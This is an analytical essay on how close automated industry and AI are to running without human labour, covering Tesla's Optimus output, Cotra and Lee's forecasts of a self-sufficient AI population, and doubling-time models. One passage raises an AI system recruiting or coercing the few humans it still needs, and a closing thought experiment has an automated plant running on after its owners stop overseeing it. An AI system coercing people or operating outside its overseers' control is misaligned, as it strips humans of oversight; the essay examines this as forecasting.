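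Machines in mines are more spread out than those in factories, and their surroundings are less predictable. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and ore trains in Western Australia and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. But people still have to go to the mines to service the trucks, mend conveyors and prepare blasts.

Much of the remaining work is irregular, and company announcements seldom describe it. An engineer who worked for a machining company has given a more useful account. The company had been trying to automate production fully for more than ten years. Its robotic cells combined machine tools with parts cleaners and measuring machines, and they commonly ran for six hours or more without human help. The engineer listed these leftover jobs:

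| Job for a person | How often, or how much |
|---|---|
| Replacing worn cutting edges with a screwdriver | Once or twice a shift |
| Getting parts back to the right size afterwards | 30 to 60 minutes each time |
| Clearing tangled metal shavings | Every 15 minutes in bad cases |
| Cleaning out shavings trapped between a part and its clamp | From time to time |
| Dealing with a wrong adjustment after the machine measured a dirty part | One or two scrapped parts each time |
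| Measuring parts again after software lost the data | About 100 parts |

People also had to prepare the cutting instructions for each new part. The cell stood idle until they did, and a tool could crash into the work if nobody had checked the instructions. Two robots failed because badly placed wires flexed too often. The company had bought driverless vehicles to carry parts between cells, but they sat unused for over a decade because even simple jobs proved nearly impossible to automate completely.

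This is one person's account of one company, but the details are specific and the company had strong reasons to succeed. It was also making a lot of money. Its automated cells were more productive than manual machining despite all the interruptions, which explains why a firm can be content to stop well short of full automation. If the staff had left for good, many of the cells would probably have stopped or started making scrap within a day.

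An advocate of self-copying machine shops replied to the engineer that each software fault needs fixing only once. If an AI system ran the shops, people could add the solution to its training or instructions. But if the number of shops doubled every year, the help each shop needed would have to halve every year to keep the total amount of human help constant. The advocate hoped this would happen but admitted there was no proof that it would.

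### Optimus as a test case

In February 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, wrote that Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, would be the first von Neumann machine and could create a civilisation unaided on any suitable planet. Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus’ most sci-fi potential yet* quotes the post. "Von Neumann machine" popularly means a machine that travels to other worlds and copies itself from local materials, which goes well beyond what von Neumann designed. To fit that description, a group of Optimus robots would have to mine and refine metals, make chips, and build the factories that make more robots.

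People and other machines currently make Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In May, Tesla stopped making two car models in Fremont, California. Crews then removed the old line and installed new equipment, some of it from Germany, in about four months, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk outlines Tesla Optimus production expectations* (2026). The robot has roughly 10,000 unique parts. Tesla has described it as its hardest product ever to scale up, because no supply chain existed for humanoid robots, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026).

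Tesla publishes no production figures for its Optimus robots and has not confirmed the best estimate, which comes from the news site The Information. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays that site's findings that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, and that managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Teslarati repeats an unsourced claim that more than 1,000 robots were already at work in the factory in January, which seems doubtful if Tesla was making only a few dozen a week months later. On 3 December Tesla still gave no figure for robots built or delivered, according to the German stock-market report *Tesla Aktie*.

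A tenfold increase in a few months would be fast growth, but most of the robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Lambert reports that those working in its factories are confined to supervised areas and programmed for specific tasks. Their hands break easily, parts have arrived misaligned on the assembly line, and suppliers have struggled to maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla doesn't plan to sell this version of the robot.

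Musk warned in July that production of Tesla's Optimus robot would be "extremely slow at first, as everything is new". On 21 October Tesla announced that it had started production on its high-volume lines. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), Tesla called the robots "the first production-quality bots we've built", so those it built over the summer were presumably of a lower standard. Most of a line for a million robots a year is in place, but Musk said it would take at least a year to reach the full rate of about 20,000 a week.

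Musk expected Tesla to deliver Optimus robots to other companies around the end of 2027, but said it first had to solve problems with the AI, the mechanical design and reliability, including making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but tough enough for constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. Tesla's engineers also have doubts about the reliability of the custom gears. At the annual meeting in December, Musk still expected a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026).

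The AI problem is partly a shortage of data. Tesla's cars send back recordings that help to train its driving software, but no comparable fleet of robots exists. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and let them practise. At 500 a week, one reading of "several hundred", building this training fleet would take 20 to 40 weeks if every robot went into training and none broke down. The robots will first learn by watching people, so even large-scale training would start with human labour.

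Comparable figures for other manufacturers are hard to find. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that a robot from the American company Figure worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for eleven months and took part in more than 30,000 vehicle production cycles. It handled materials and did assembly and inspection work beside human teams. The Chinese company Unitree has shipped thousands of robots, and its G1 model starts at about $16,000. These figures measure different things, since a shipped robot may do no useful work, and production cycle counts are weak evidence of how often someone had to step in. But they show that Tesla is one of several companies making humanoid robots, and Lambert thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along.

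Tesla's difficulties in 2026 show how far Optimus has to go, though they can't refute Musk's claim about von Neumann machines, which concerns the future. Even an excellent humanoid robot would replace only an industry's labour, and someone would still have to supply the mines, refineries and chip plants where it would work. Tesla has begun early construction of its own chip plant in Texas, partly to supply its robots, but a chip plant relies on specialised equipment from other firms.

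### The milestone of a self-sufficient AI population

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a "self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone that covers the whole industry. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines this as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence", a term people use so loosely that they can't agree whether such intelligence already exists.

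Such a population would first have to repair its power supply, buildings and machines to keep itself running. It could then add copies for a while by making its software more efficient. Further growth would require new hardware, so robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. Over longer periods, the population would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and cope with changes in its environment.

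The milestone depends on how people use AI systems as well as on what the systems can do. Even if an AI system were capable of running a power station through robots, it could lose electricity if the people still doing that work suddenly died. Planned Obsolescence also anticipates a period in which machines do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few people still working are essential.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She discussed the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

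Both forecasts are personal judgements rather than results from a model. Cotra bases hers on the expectation that companies will automate physical and software work at the same time, and that AI systems will become much more intelligent in general. Lee bases his on the history of earlier robots. Six years before the discussion, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The delivery company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Driverless taxis also work, but Lee expects building enough of them to take years.

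Cotra expects much faster adoption in the AI industry, which is less regulated than the taxi industry and already keen to automate its own work. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that once AI systems were capable enough, practical obstacles would delay adoption by no more than a couple of years. This is more plausible for chip designers than for copper mines or electricity grids, which have other owners and other customers. She replies that AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that automated slowly, but she calls the size of the delay an open research problem.

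### Hands, repair and know-how

Cotra thinks poor brains are the main reason humanoid robots aren't very useful, while Lee places more emphasis on the limits of their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions, so it can pick up a fragile object with just enough force to hold it. This is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who led the discussion, mentioned a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He says engineers lack the right training data because they have no sensors that could record the signals behind human touch. Others reply that a robot could use different senses, as driverless cars use lasers and radar to make up for what cameras miss.

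Tesla's experience gives both Cotra and Lee some support. The company lacks training data, as Cotra would expect, but its engineers also single out the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware. Neither the robots nor the forecasts show whether engineers lack the money or the knowledge to build better hands. Cotra asks whether someone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, engineers would mainly have to make it cheaper, and costs tend to fall as production increases. Lee accepts that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks with poor hands, especially if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs. That redesign would be easiest in new factories and hardest in existing tunnels, crawl spaces and old power stations.

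Lee has the stronger argument about repair. Cotra suggested that if production doubled each year and everyone agreed that robots' bodies were adequate, forecasters should extend the trend until there were enough robots. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once production takes off. But he pointed out that a robot is useless if an elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, and that no learning curve predicts when this will stop happening.

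Wear limits the number of robots in service to the production rate multiplied by how long each robot lasts. A factory that made 20,000 robots a week could sustain about 87,000 if they lasted a month, or 5.2 million if they lasted five years. If robots last only a month, each has to do at least as much work in that month as it takes to build another, including its share of the mining and chip-making, or the population will shrink. Repairs would make robots last longer but take up some of their time. Lee notes, however, that an AI system that needed only a thousand robot bodies could keep running despite weekly breakdowns by repairing or replacing them.

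Another disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like the setting that stops a particular machine from going wrong.

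Cotra suggests two ways AI systems could acquire experienced workers' knowledge. Companies could train the systems on it while the workers are still there, because automating valuable work is profitable. Or the systems could become good enough learners to start from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating chip plants would be very profitable. He guesses that most routine jobs there are already gone and that people remain to fix machines, although he admits he doesn't know the industry well. Collier and Cotra replied that demand for AI chips already strains TSMC, and that a shortage of trained workers makes it harder to build plants in the United States. If so, companies have a strong reason to record what experienced workers know.

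Recording how workers do their jobs takes time, however, and a company has to do it before they leave. If a factory is abandoned in a bankruptcy, the staff who lose their jobs have little reason to explain their work to a machine. An AI system that could learn by trial and error would depend less on them, but its mistakes would use up parts and material. In a chip plant, where a wafer takes months to finish, the system could also take a long time to discover a mistake.

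### The last 1 per cent of the work

Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest. A specialised robot fixed to the floor is usually cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid. It can do most of a task if a person brings it a box of parts, which leaves little reason to build a second robot to carry the box. Robots and people would then remain complements for a long time, and output could grow without firms employing fewer people.

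Those people would also have to be in many different places. Cotra asked whether millions of robots could support an AI population with the help of only a few thousand humans. Lee thought not, and mentioned mining, logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and connecting fibres in crawl spaces. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be there to handle problems the machines can't. He thought such a society would need tens of millions of people, although he was unsure of the number.

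Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will do the leftover jobs. People first automated mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess one at a time, using a special method for each. Language models then learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained them on a broad range of material. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. This also answers Collier's objection that nobody has much incentive to automate the production of each of the thousands of obscure components in the supply chain, since a robot that could learn any job would not need a separate development project for each one.

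Tesla's training plan shows a weakness in the analogy. Developers of language models could start with a huge quantity of existing text, but nobody has a similar record of physical work, so Tesla intends to build thousands of robots to create one. If general-purpose robots arrive anyway, Lee's argument becomes much weaker, because it depends on people being cheaper than robots for the awkward jobs. If they don't, the last 1 per cent could still need people for decades, even though no single task in it is impossible to automate.

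Cotra also thinks that AI systems might bypass humanoid robots. Very intelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out. He compares the human body to a bird, which engineers still can't imitate closely even though they can build airliners, and suggests that matching some of the body's abilities might take a different kind of technology and decades of work. Cotra's forecast includes some chance of this route, but it is much more speculative than the one through robots and factories because nobody has demonstrated such machines.

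Over the next few years, both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots work, and Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. Evidence from 2026 suggests that production has risen quickly, which Lee said would move him towards an earlier date, but there is little sign yet that the robots last long or can do unfamiliar work.

### Counting the people that machines still need

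Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to replace the guess with a map of the whole production process, showing what people and machines do at each stage, from power generation to chip-making. They could then estimate how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, and track how the number still needed changed over time. She told Lee she wants this because the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters a great deal. Once a few thousand or a few hundred were enough, an AI system might be able to recruit or coerce them.

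The skills required of the remaining people also matter. A machine population that needed a thousand chip engineers would be in a different position from one that needed a thousand people to follow instructions through an earpiece. Lee thinks the second arrangement could become possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, though it would take far more than a thousand people, and he hopes nobody would accept it.

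The number of people needed would depend on how long the machines had to keep running. A data centre with spare parts in its storeroom might need very few people to last a month. To last twenty years, it would need replacement chips, as well as the mines, chemical works and transport that chip plants rely on. A useful count would therefore state the number of AI systems and give the number of people needed to keep them running for several different periods.

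Researchers could start with single plants, which are much easier to measure. They could record how long each plant runs after the last person leaves, what stops it, and how many people it would take to keep it going for a week, a month or a year. At the machining company, the first thing to stop a cell would often have been a worn cutting edge that someone could replace with a screwdriver.

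## How fast could such a system grow?

Published estimates of the doubling time for an industry that uses present-day methods but needs no human labour range from about nine months to three years. World output currently doubles every 20 to 30 years, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The estimates all assume machines that can replace every worker, and don't predict when such machines will exist. Growth also depends on how quickly machinery wears out and how much of it has to come from outside the system, and either factor can stop a system that would grow quickly in theory.

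### Building, wearing out and dying out

Suppose that each tonne of machinery in a system builds b tonnes of new machinery a year, and that a fraction w of the machinery wears out each year. A system with K tonnes of machinery then grows at the rate

dK/dt = (b − w)K

If it starts with K₀ tonnes, it has K₀e^((b − w)t) tonnes after t years. Setting this equal to 2K₀ gives

doubling time = ln 2 / (b − w)

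where ln 2 is about 0.69. A system that builds 0.8 tonnes per tonne each year and loses a tenth of its machinery doubles in about a year. If it loses four tenths, it takes 1.7 years, and if it loses seven tenths, it takes almost seven. At eight tenths it stops growing, although its machines work as fast as before.

In this model, machinery lasts 1/w years on average and builds b times its own mass each year, so its reproduction number is b/w. A plant that needs a year to copy itself but fails after ten months without human repair has a reproduction number of 10/12, or about 0.83. A hundred such plants leave 83 in the next generation, 69 in the one after that, and 16 after ten generations.

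The figure of 0.83 assumes that other plants can take over an unfinished copy. If each plant worked alone and failed at exactly ten months, none would finish a copy, and the reproduction number would be zero.

If a repair crew can keep the same plant running for five years, its reproduction number rises to 5 and the number of plants doubles about every ten months. If the crew leaves, the reproduction number drops back to 0.83 and the population starts to shrink. The growth rate of staffed plants is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after the staff left.

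The reproduction number shows whether a system spreads but not how quickly. A plant that takes ten years to copy itself and lasts fifty has a reproduction number of 5 but doubles only about every nine years. One that takes a month to copy itself and lasts six weeks has a reproduction number of only 1.5 but doubles about every two months.

### Growth that depends on imports

Incomplete closure matters little at first but much more as the system grows. Suppose a 100-tonne seed doubles every year and makes 96 per cent of its own mass, the highest figure in the early studies of space factories. The other 4 per cent consists of vitamin parts, which must be imported. If imports are unlimited, the system reaches 102,400 tonnes in ten years. By then it has imported about 4,100 tonnes of parts, 41 times the mass of the original seed, and half of those arrived in the final year.

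If supplied parts make up 4 per cent of new machinery by mass and suppliers can deliver only 40 tonnes of them a year, the system can add at most 1,000 tonnes of machinery a year. It can still double in the fourth year, which takes 32 tonnes of parts. Doubling in the fifth year would take 64 tonnes, so from then on growth is linear.

| End of year | Unlimited imports (tonnes) | Imports capped at 40 tonnes a year (tonnes) |
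|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 3,600 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 7,600 |

Stockpiling helps a little. If the system bought its full 40 tonnes a year from the start and stored what it didn't need, it could also double in the fifth year and would have 10,100 tonnes after ten years. Raising closure to 99 per cent would delay linear growth by two years. Wear tightens the cap, because replacements also need vitamin parts. If a tenth of the machinery wore out each year, growth would stop at 10,000 tonnes because replacements would use all 40 tonnes.

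### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Recent writing about automated growth often uses the term "industrial explosion." In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use it to mean a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to have three stages, though they describe the paper as a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through wearable sensors and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double what workers produce and triple the output of their organisations, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double output again. They round the result to a tenfold increase, which happens only once because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and a network of factories can copy itself.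 In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the second stage in two ways. First, they compare the value of factories with the value of what factories produce. American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 to add $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. Second, they estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. They suppose that a robot would do six times as much as a manual worker in the United States, partly by working day and night. Such a worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would earn back its price in five months.

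The note's summary table inverts both doubling-time formulas, dividing yearly output by cost instead of cost by yearly output. It also gives the manufacturing figures in billions, which must be a mistake for trillions. Neither error affects the results, because Davidson and Hadshar use the correct formulas in their calculations and the ratio is the same in either unit.

More importantly, both calculations give a payback time, which ignores wear and also ignores the fact that new machinery can start building before the full period is over. The growth equation includes both:

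| Basis of estimate | Build rate per year | Average life of machinery | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing | 0.48 | Unlimited | 1.4 years |
| US manufacturing | 0.48 | 10 years | 1.8 years |
| US manufacturing | 0.48 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Humanoid robots | 2.4 | Unlimited | 3.5 months |
| Humanoid robots | 2.4 | 5 years | 3.8 months |
| Humanoid robots | 2.4 | 1 year | 5.9 months |
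| Humanoid robots | 2.4 | 1 month | Never doubles |

The lifetimes are assumptions. For manufacturing, the two omissions roughly cancel out if machinery lasts ten years. A robot has to last at least five months to replace itself. If robots wore out after a month, which Musk has said Tesla must avoid with Optimus, their reproduction number would be 0.2.

Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the manufacturing estimate to a year or less, mainly because highly capable AI systems might run factories two to four times as fast. They lengthen the robot estimate because a fast-growing industry would have to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones, and building in a hurry costs more. They then bring the robot estimate back down to about a year because mental labour would be free. The two methods agree only after these large adjustments, for which there is little data. Their conclusions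 also vary, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" in the appendix.

Another weakness of the robot calculation is that it treats earning the price of a second robot as equivalent to making one. A single buyer can order another from an existing factory, but if every robot owner did so, the factory, its suppliers and their mines would all have to double too.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) find that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in under six months, even after $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and wear. But they note that new power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, not counting delays for permits. In their example, automated factories could double in number every two years if they made only more factories. If three quarters of them made factories and the rest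 made other goods, the total would grow by 75 per cent every two years and double in about two and a half years.

### An estimate from national accounts

The most detailed calculation so far is Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series that uses American input-output tables. These tables record what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Binder combines tables for 398 sectors with data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out. In effect, he solves the growth equation for all the industries at once.

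The result, called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything and had the right mix of industries. In that mix, machinery makes up 17.1 per cent of output, compared with 1.1 per cent today, and construction makes up 19.5 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent.

Binder replaces human workers with $30,000 robots and rented computing power, then adds other costs one at a time. His growth rates correspond to these doubling times, in years:

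| Costs included so far | Factories run as they do now | Factories staffed day and night | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy in the second row would double in 2.1 years with factories running as they do now. The share of output that goes into new machinery, shown in the last row, matters more. If that share is s, the growth rate is sb − w. With b at 0.8 and w at 0.1, as in the first example, the system doubles in a year if it invests everything, in 2.3 years if it invests half, and in nearly twelve if it invests a fifth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that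 people now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most investment replaces worn-out capital. He argues that this is because extra factories would have no workers to run them, and that competing firms and countries would invest far more if robots could do the work.

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder expects that, starting from today's mix, total production would take several years to double for the first time, because machine tools and robots would be in short supply. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

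Growth in robot production today is a poor check on these estimates because people still make the robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that 2025 output was about 16,000 humanoid robots, doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, doubling every eight years. Humanoid production is growing from a tiny base, while robotic arms are an established product whose output is growing far more slowly than a self-replicating industry would need.

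Several estimates come out at about a year, but they are not independent confirmations of one another. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with the idea of comparing capital with its output, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. All of the estimates also assume full automation. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right. Binder himself writes that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and adds that this "may be right".

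An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), weighed nine arguments against very fast growth and found most unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted, partly because questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks remained unanswered.

### Could doubling take only weeks?

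Faster doubling would require better technology. Davidson and Hadshar base part of their argument on experience curves, which show how costs fall as production accumulates. In the studies they collect, costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of cumulative production in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy, and about three in the economy as a whole. If robots became half as expensive to make, a given amount of industry could make them twice as fast. They expect the cost of robots to halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

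This makes growth accelerate very quickly. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. If the pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within six years, so it has to break down at some point.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that point from the number of humanoid robots the Earth could power. They assume each robot uses 100 watts, like a human body, and the robots get 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the planet. This allows 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many as people have ever made. By then the doubling time would have fallen from a year to a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on their middle one, and less than a second on their most aggressive one. The last result mainly shows that the method fails when extrapolated this far. If costs halved only after every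 ten doublings, as they do at the slow end of the energy and chemical figures, the doubling time would still be more than six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that mines or factories might improve more slowly than robots and limit the growth of the whole system.

Their other argument is that fruit flies, which have brains, can double in number in days, and rats in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, though not that an industry could. Flies and rats feed on organic matter that other organisms have already made, which is closer to assembling supplied parts than to starting from ore. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. It is a better comparison because it lives on light, air, water and dissolved minerals, but it makes only more duckweed, while a self-replicating industry would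 have to make steel, motors and chips.

The fourth part of Binder's series estimates the limit on growth more directly, from how soon an energy system could supply the energy needed to build another. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. The growth rate of an economy that runs on such panels can't exceed one divided by the payback time, even if nothing else limits it. With today's technology, the solar power system of an electrified American economy would take about 1.6 years to pay back what went into building it, so the economy couldn't double in less than about 1.1 years. Machine tools take about a month to pay back.

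Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive outdoors for decades. Binder designs a much lighter system, including storage and transmission over 1,000 kilometres, that lasts one year. He calculates that it would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to build it. Including the factories and the delays in building and supplying them, he estimates that such a system could double in 16 days. Other versions give doubling times between about ten days and a month.

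These are limits set by energy, not forecasts for a whole industry. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder thinks robots and chips, with their longer supply chains, could slow growth more than energy does. An industry powered by disposable panels would also lose its power supply within about a year if it stopped maintaining itself.

### What could slow growth down

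Construction time is an obvious objection, but a factory that takes two years to build doesn't force an industry to take two years to double. Existing factories can start several new ones at once. If new machinery takes τ years to start work and nothing wears out, the growth rate g satisfies

g = be^(−gτ)

When b is 0.8, a system with no delay doubles in 0.9 years. A one-year delay raises the doubling time to 1.4 years, and a two-year delay raises it to 1.8. Binder adds that most materials are not tied up for the whole construction period, so the effective delay is about half that period. His best case is Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which he says took 168 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse give ten months for the same factory, presumably counting to a later stage.

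Opening a new mine often takes more than ten years from exploration to production. But mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so in Binder's calculation, metal mines that needed two or three times as much equipment would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. The calculation assumes that money and machines can speed up mining, but they may not speed up the search for ore.

Oil is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the recoverable oil. Industry would double in about 1.5 years if it switched to solar power with batteries, or about 1.4 years with nuclear power, compared with 0.9 years on fossil fuels.

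Energy and minerals also limit how long growth could last. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the oceans could supply a hundred times present energy use. Real panels would need several times that area, because they waste most of the light. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, so an industry that doubled every year would reach it in under seven years.

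They estimate that the same expansion would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, while known and estimated undiscovered deposits hold 6.6 billion. They suggest getting the rest from ordinary rock and claim that 15 per cent of the copper in the continental crust would be enough, though by their own figures 0.015 per cent would be. But at the average concentration they give, each tonne of copper would require nearly 17,000 tonnes of rock, compared with about 200 tonnes in mines today. Using less copper looks more practical. Binder's short-lived solar design needs about a sixth as much per megawatt, although it would exhaust present reserves of iodine and caesium after two or three doublings of world power. Iodine is also available from seawater, and Binder thinks other designs could avoid caesium.

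Chips could be harder to replace. Replying to a reader as djbinder, Binder argued that chip-making is too small a part of industry's equipment to limit growth, and that extra production could make up for long delivery times. He admitted that one of his larger sectors might contain a hidden bottleneck, and that growth would slow sharply if AI systems needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumed. In the capped-import example, vitamin parts made up only 4 per cent of the machinery, but a shortage of them still ended exponential growth, so a sector's small size is weak reassurance.

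Permits and regulation could slow growth far more than construction does. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if a single country waived its permits, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and Binder makes much the same argument about American states and rival countries. Such competition is a strong pressure, but the argument assumes the permissive country can get everything it needs. A country without its own chip plants would depend on others to sell it chips or the machines that make them.

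Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double at least three times before people ran out of familiar things to want. But this demand doesn't guarantee that any particular producer would keep making money. The robot that pays for itself in five months does so at today's wages, and its earnings would fall as more robots competed for the same work. Lower earnings would limit an abandoned factory that bought its vitamin parts, because it could buy only as many as its sales paid for.

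## Why would production continue after its owners have gone?

An automated plant could keep producing without its owners because most of what it needs from month to month comes from other firms, which respond to orders and payments. Power companies and most other suppliers don't check whether anyone is still in charge of a customer's factory. Production would continue until the plant ran short of something it couldn't buy, make or repair. How soon that happened would depend heavily on whether the plant was set up to expand.

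### The abandoned research division

The abandoned research division is a thought experiment, and its figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. Its automated plant has 1,000 tonnes of machinery, of which 5 per cent wears out each year. The plant makes 96 per cent of its replacement parts by mass and imports the other 4 per cent, called vitamin parts. It has 6 tonnes of vitamin parts in store when the parent company stops paying attention.

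Until then, people in several departments and outside firms supplied what the plant needed. The times in the last column are rough guesses based on ordinary commercial practice and would vary by country and contract.

| What the plant needs | Who normally provides it | How long it might last without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A power company, which the accounts department pays | As long as payments go through, then one to three months |
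| Money | Customers and the parent's finance department | Until the balance runs out or the bank asks who controls the account |
| A site | A landlord, or the parent as owner | The rest of the lease, or a few years if only property tax goes unpaid |
| Vitamin parts | Specialist suppliers, through a purchasing department | Up to three years from the store, longer if software reorders them |
| Repairs | Technicians | Hours or days in a present-day plant, years if robots really could do the work |
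| Software | Licence sellers, hosting companies and IT staff | Often a year or less, until something expires that does not renew itself |
| Legal standing | Directors who file the company's yearly returns | Often a year or more after the first missed return |

The plant runs only until the first of these fails, and that failure could be trivial. A hosting company might require a security code that it sends to the phone of an employee who left two years ago. A lapse in legal standing doesn't itself stop the machines, but it affects production when the bank finds out and freezes the account. Who is then responsible for the plant is a separate question.

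In a bankruptcy, somebody usually has the job of finding and selling everything the company owned, and a working factory with a bank account is hard to overlook. A merger could leave a plant alone for longer, because the new parent takes over hundreds of budgets and keeps funding them until someone asks what they are for. A small division that roughly breaks even inside a very large company is the most likely to escape notice, since large losses would prompt that question and large profits would attract managers who wanted the credit.

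Outsiders would see little change, because the plant would still pay its suppliers and deliver goods to its customers. A contractor who came to service the lifts would find a valid work order but might not meet any staff, which is already fairly common at automated sites. Some people might even keep working at the plant and taking instructions from its software, each assuming that someone else had authority over it.

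### Why a quiet plant outlasts a growing one

If the plant only maintains itself, it replaces 50 tonnes of machinery a year. That takes 2 tonnes of vitamin parts, so a store of 6 tonnes lasts three years. If it also adds 1,000 tonnes of new machinery a year, it needs another 40 tonnes of vitamin parts, and the store lasts 6/42 of a year, or about 52 days. In general, a plant that adds g tonnes a year uses up its store in

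6 / (2 + 0.04g) years

This leaves out the wear on the new machinery, which would shorten the time slightly.

| New machinery per year (tonnes) | Vitamin parts needed per year (tonnes) | Time until the store is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 years |
| 50 | 4 | 18 months |
| 100 | 6 | 1 year |
| 250 | 12 | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 42 | 52 days |

Even growth of 5 per cent a year, which is slow compared with estimates for an industrial explosion, halves the time a plant can survive on its store.

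Production wouldn't stop as soon as the spare parts ran out. Machines would fail one at a time, so a plant with several of each kind could keep running at reduced output for years, but a plant with only one furnace controller would stop the day it burnt out. The times in the table therefore show when decline begins.

After 52 days, the growing plant still has 5.7 of its original 6 tonnes of vitamin parts, built into about 143 tonnes of new machinery. If the robots could remove these parts in good condition, they would have enough for almost three more years of maintenance, and the plant would last as long as one that had never grown. But the software would have to detect the shortage, stop building and start dismantling the new machinery, which software with a fixed instruction to expand would not do.

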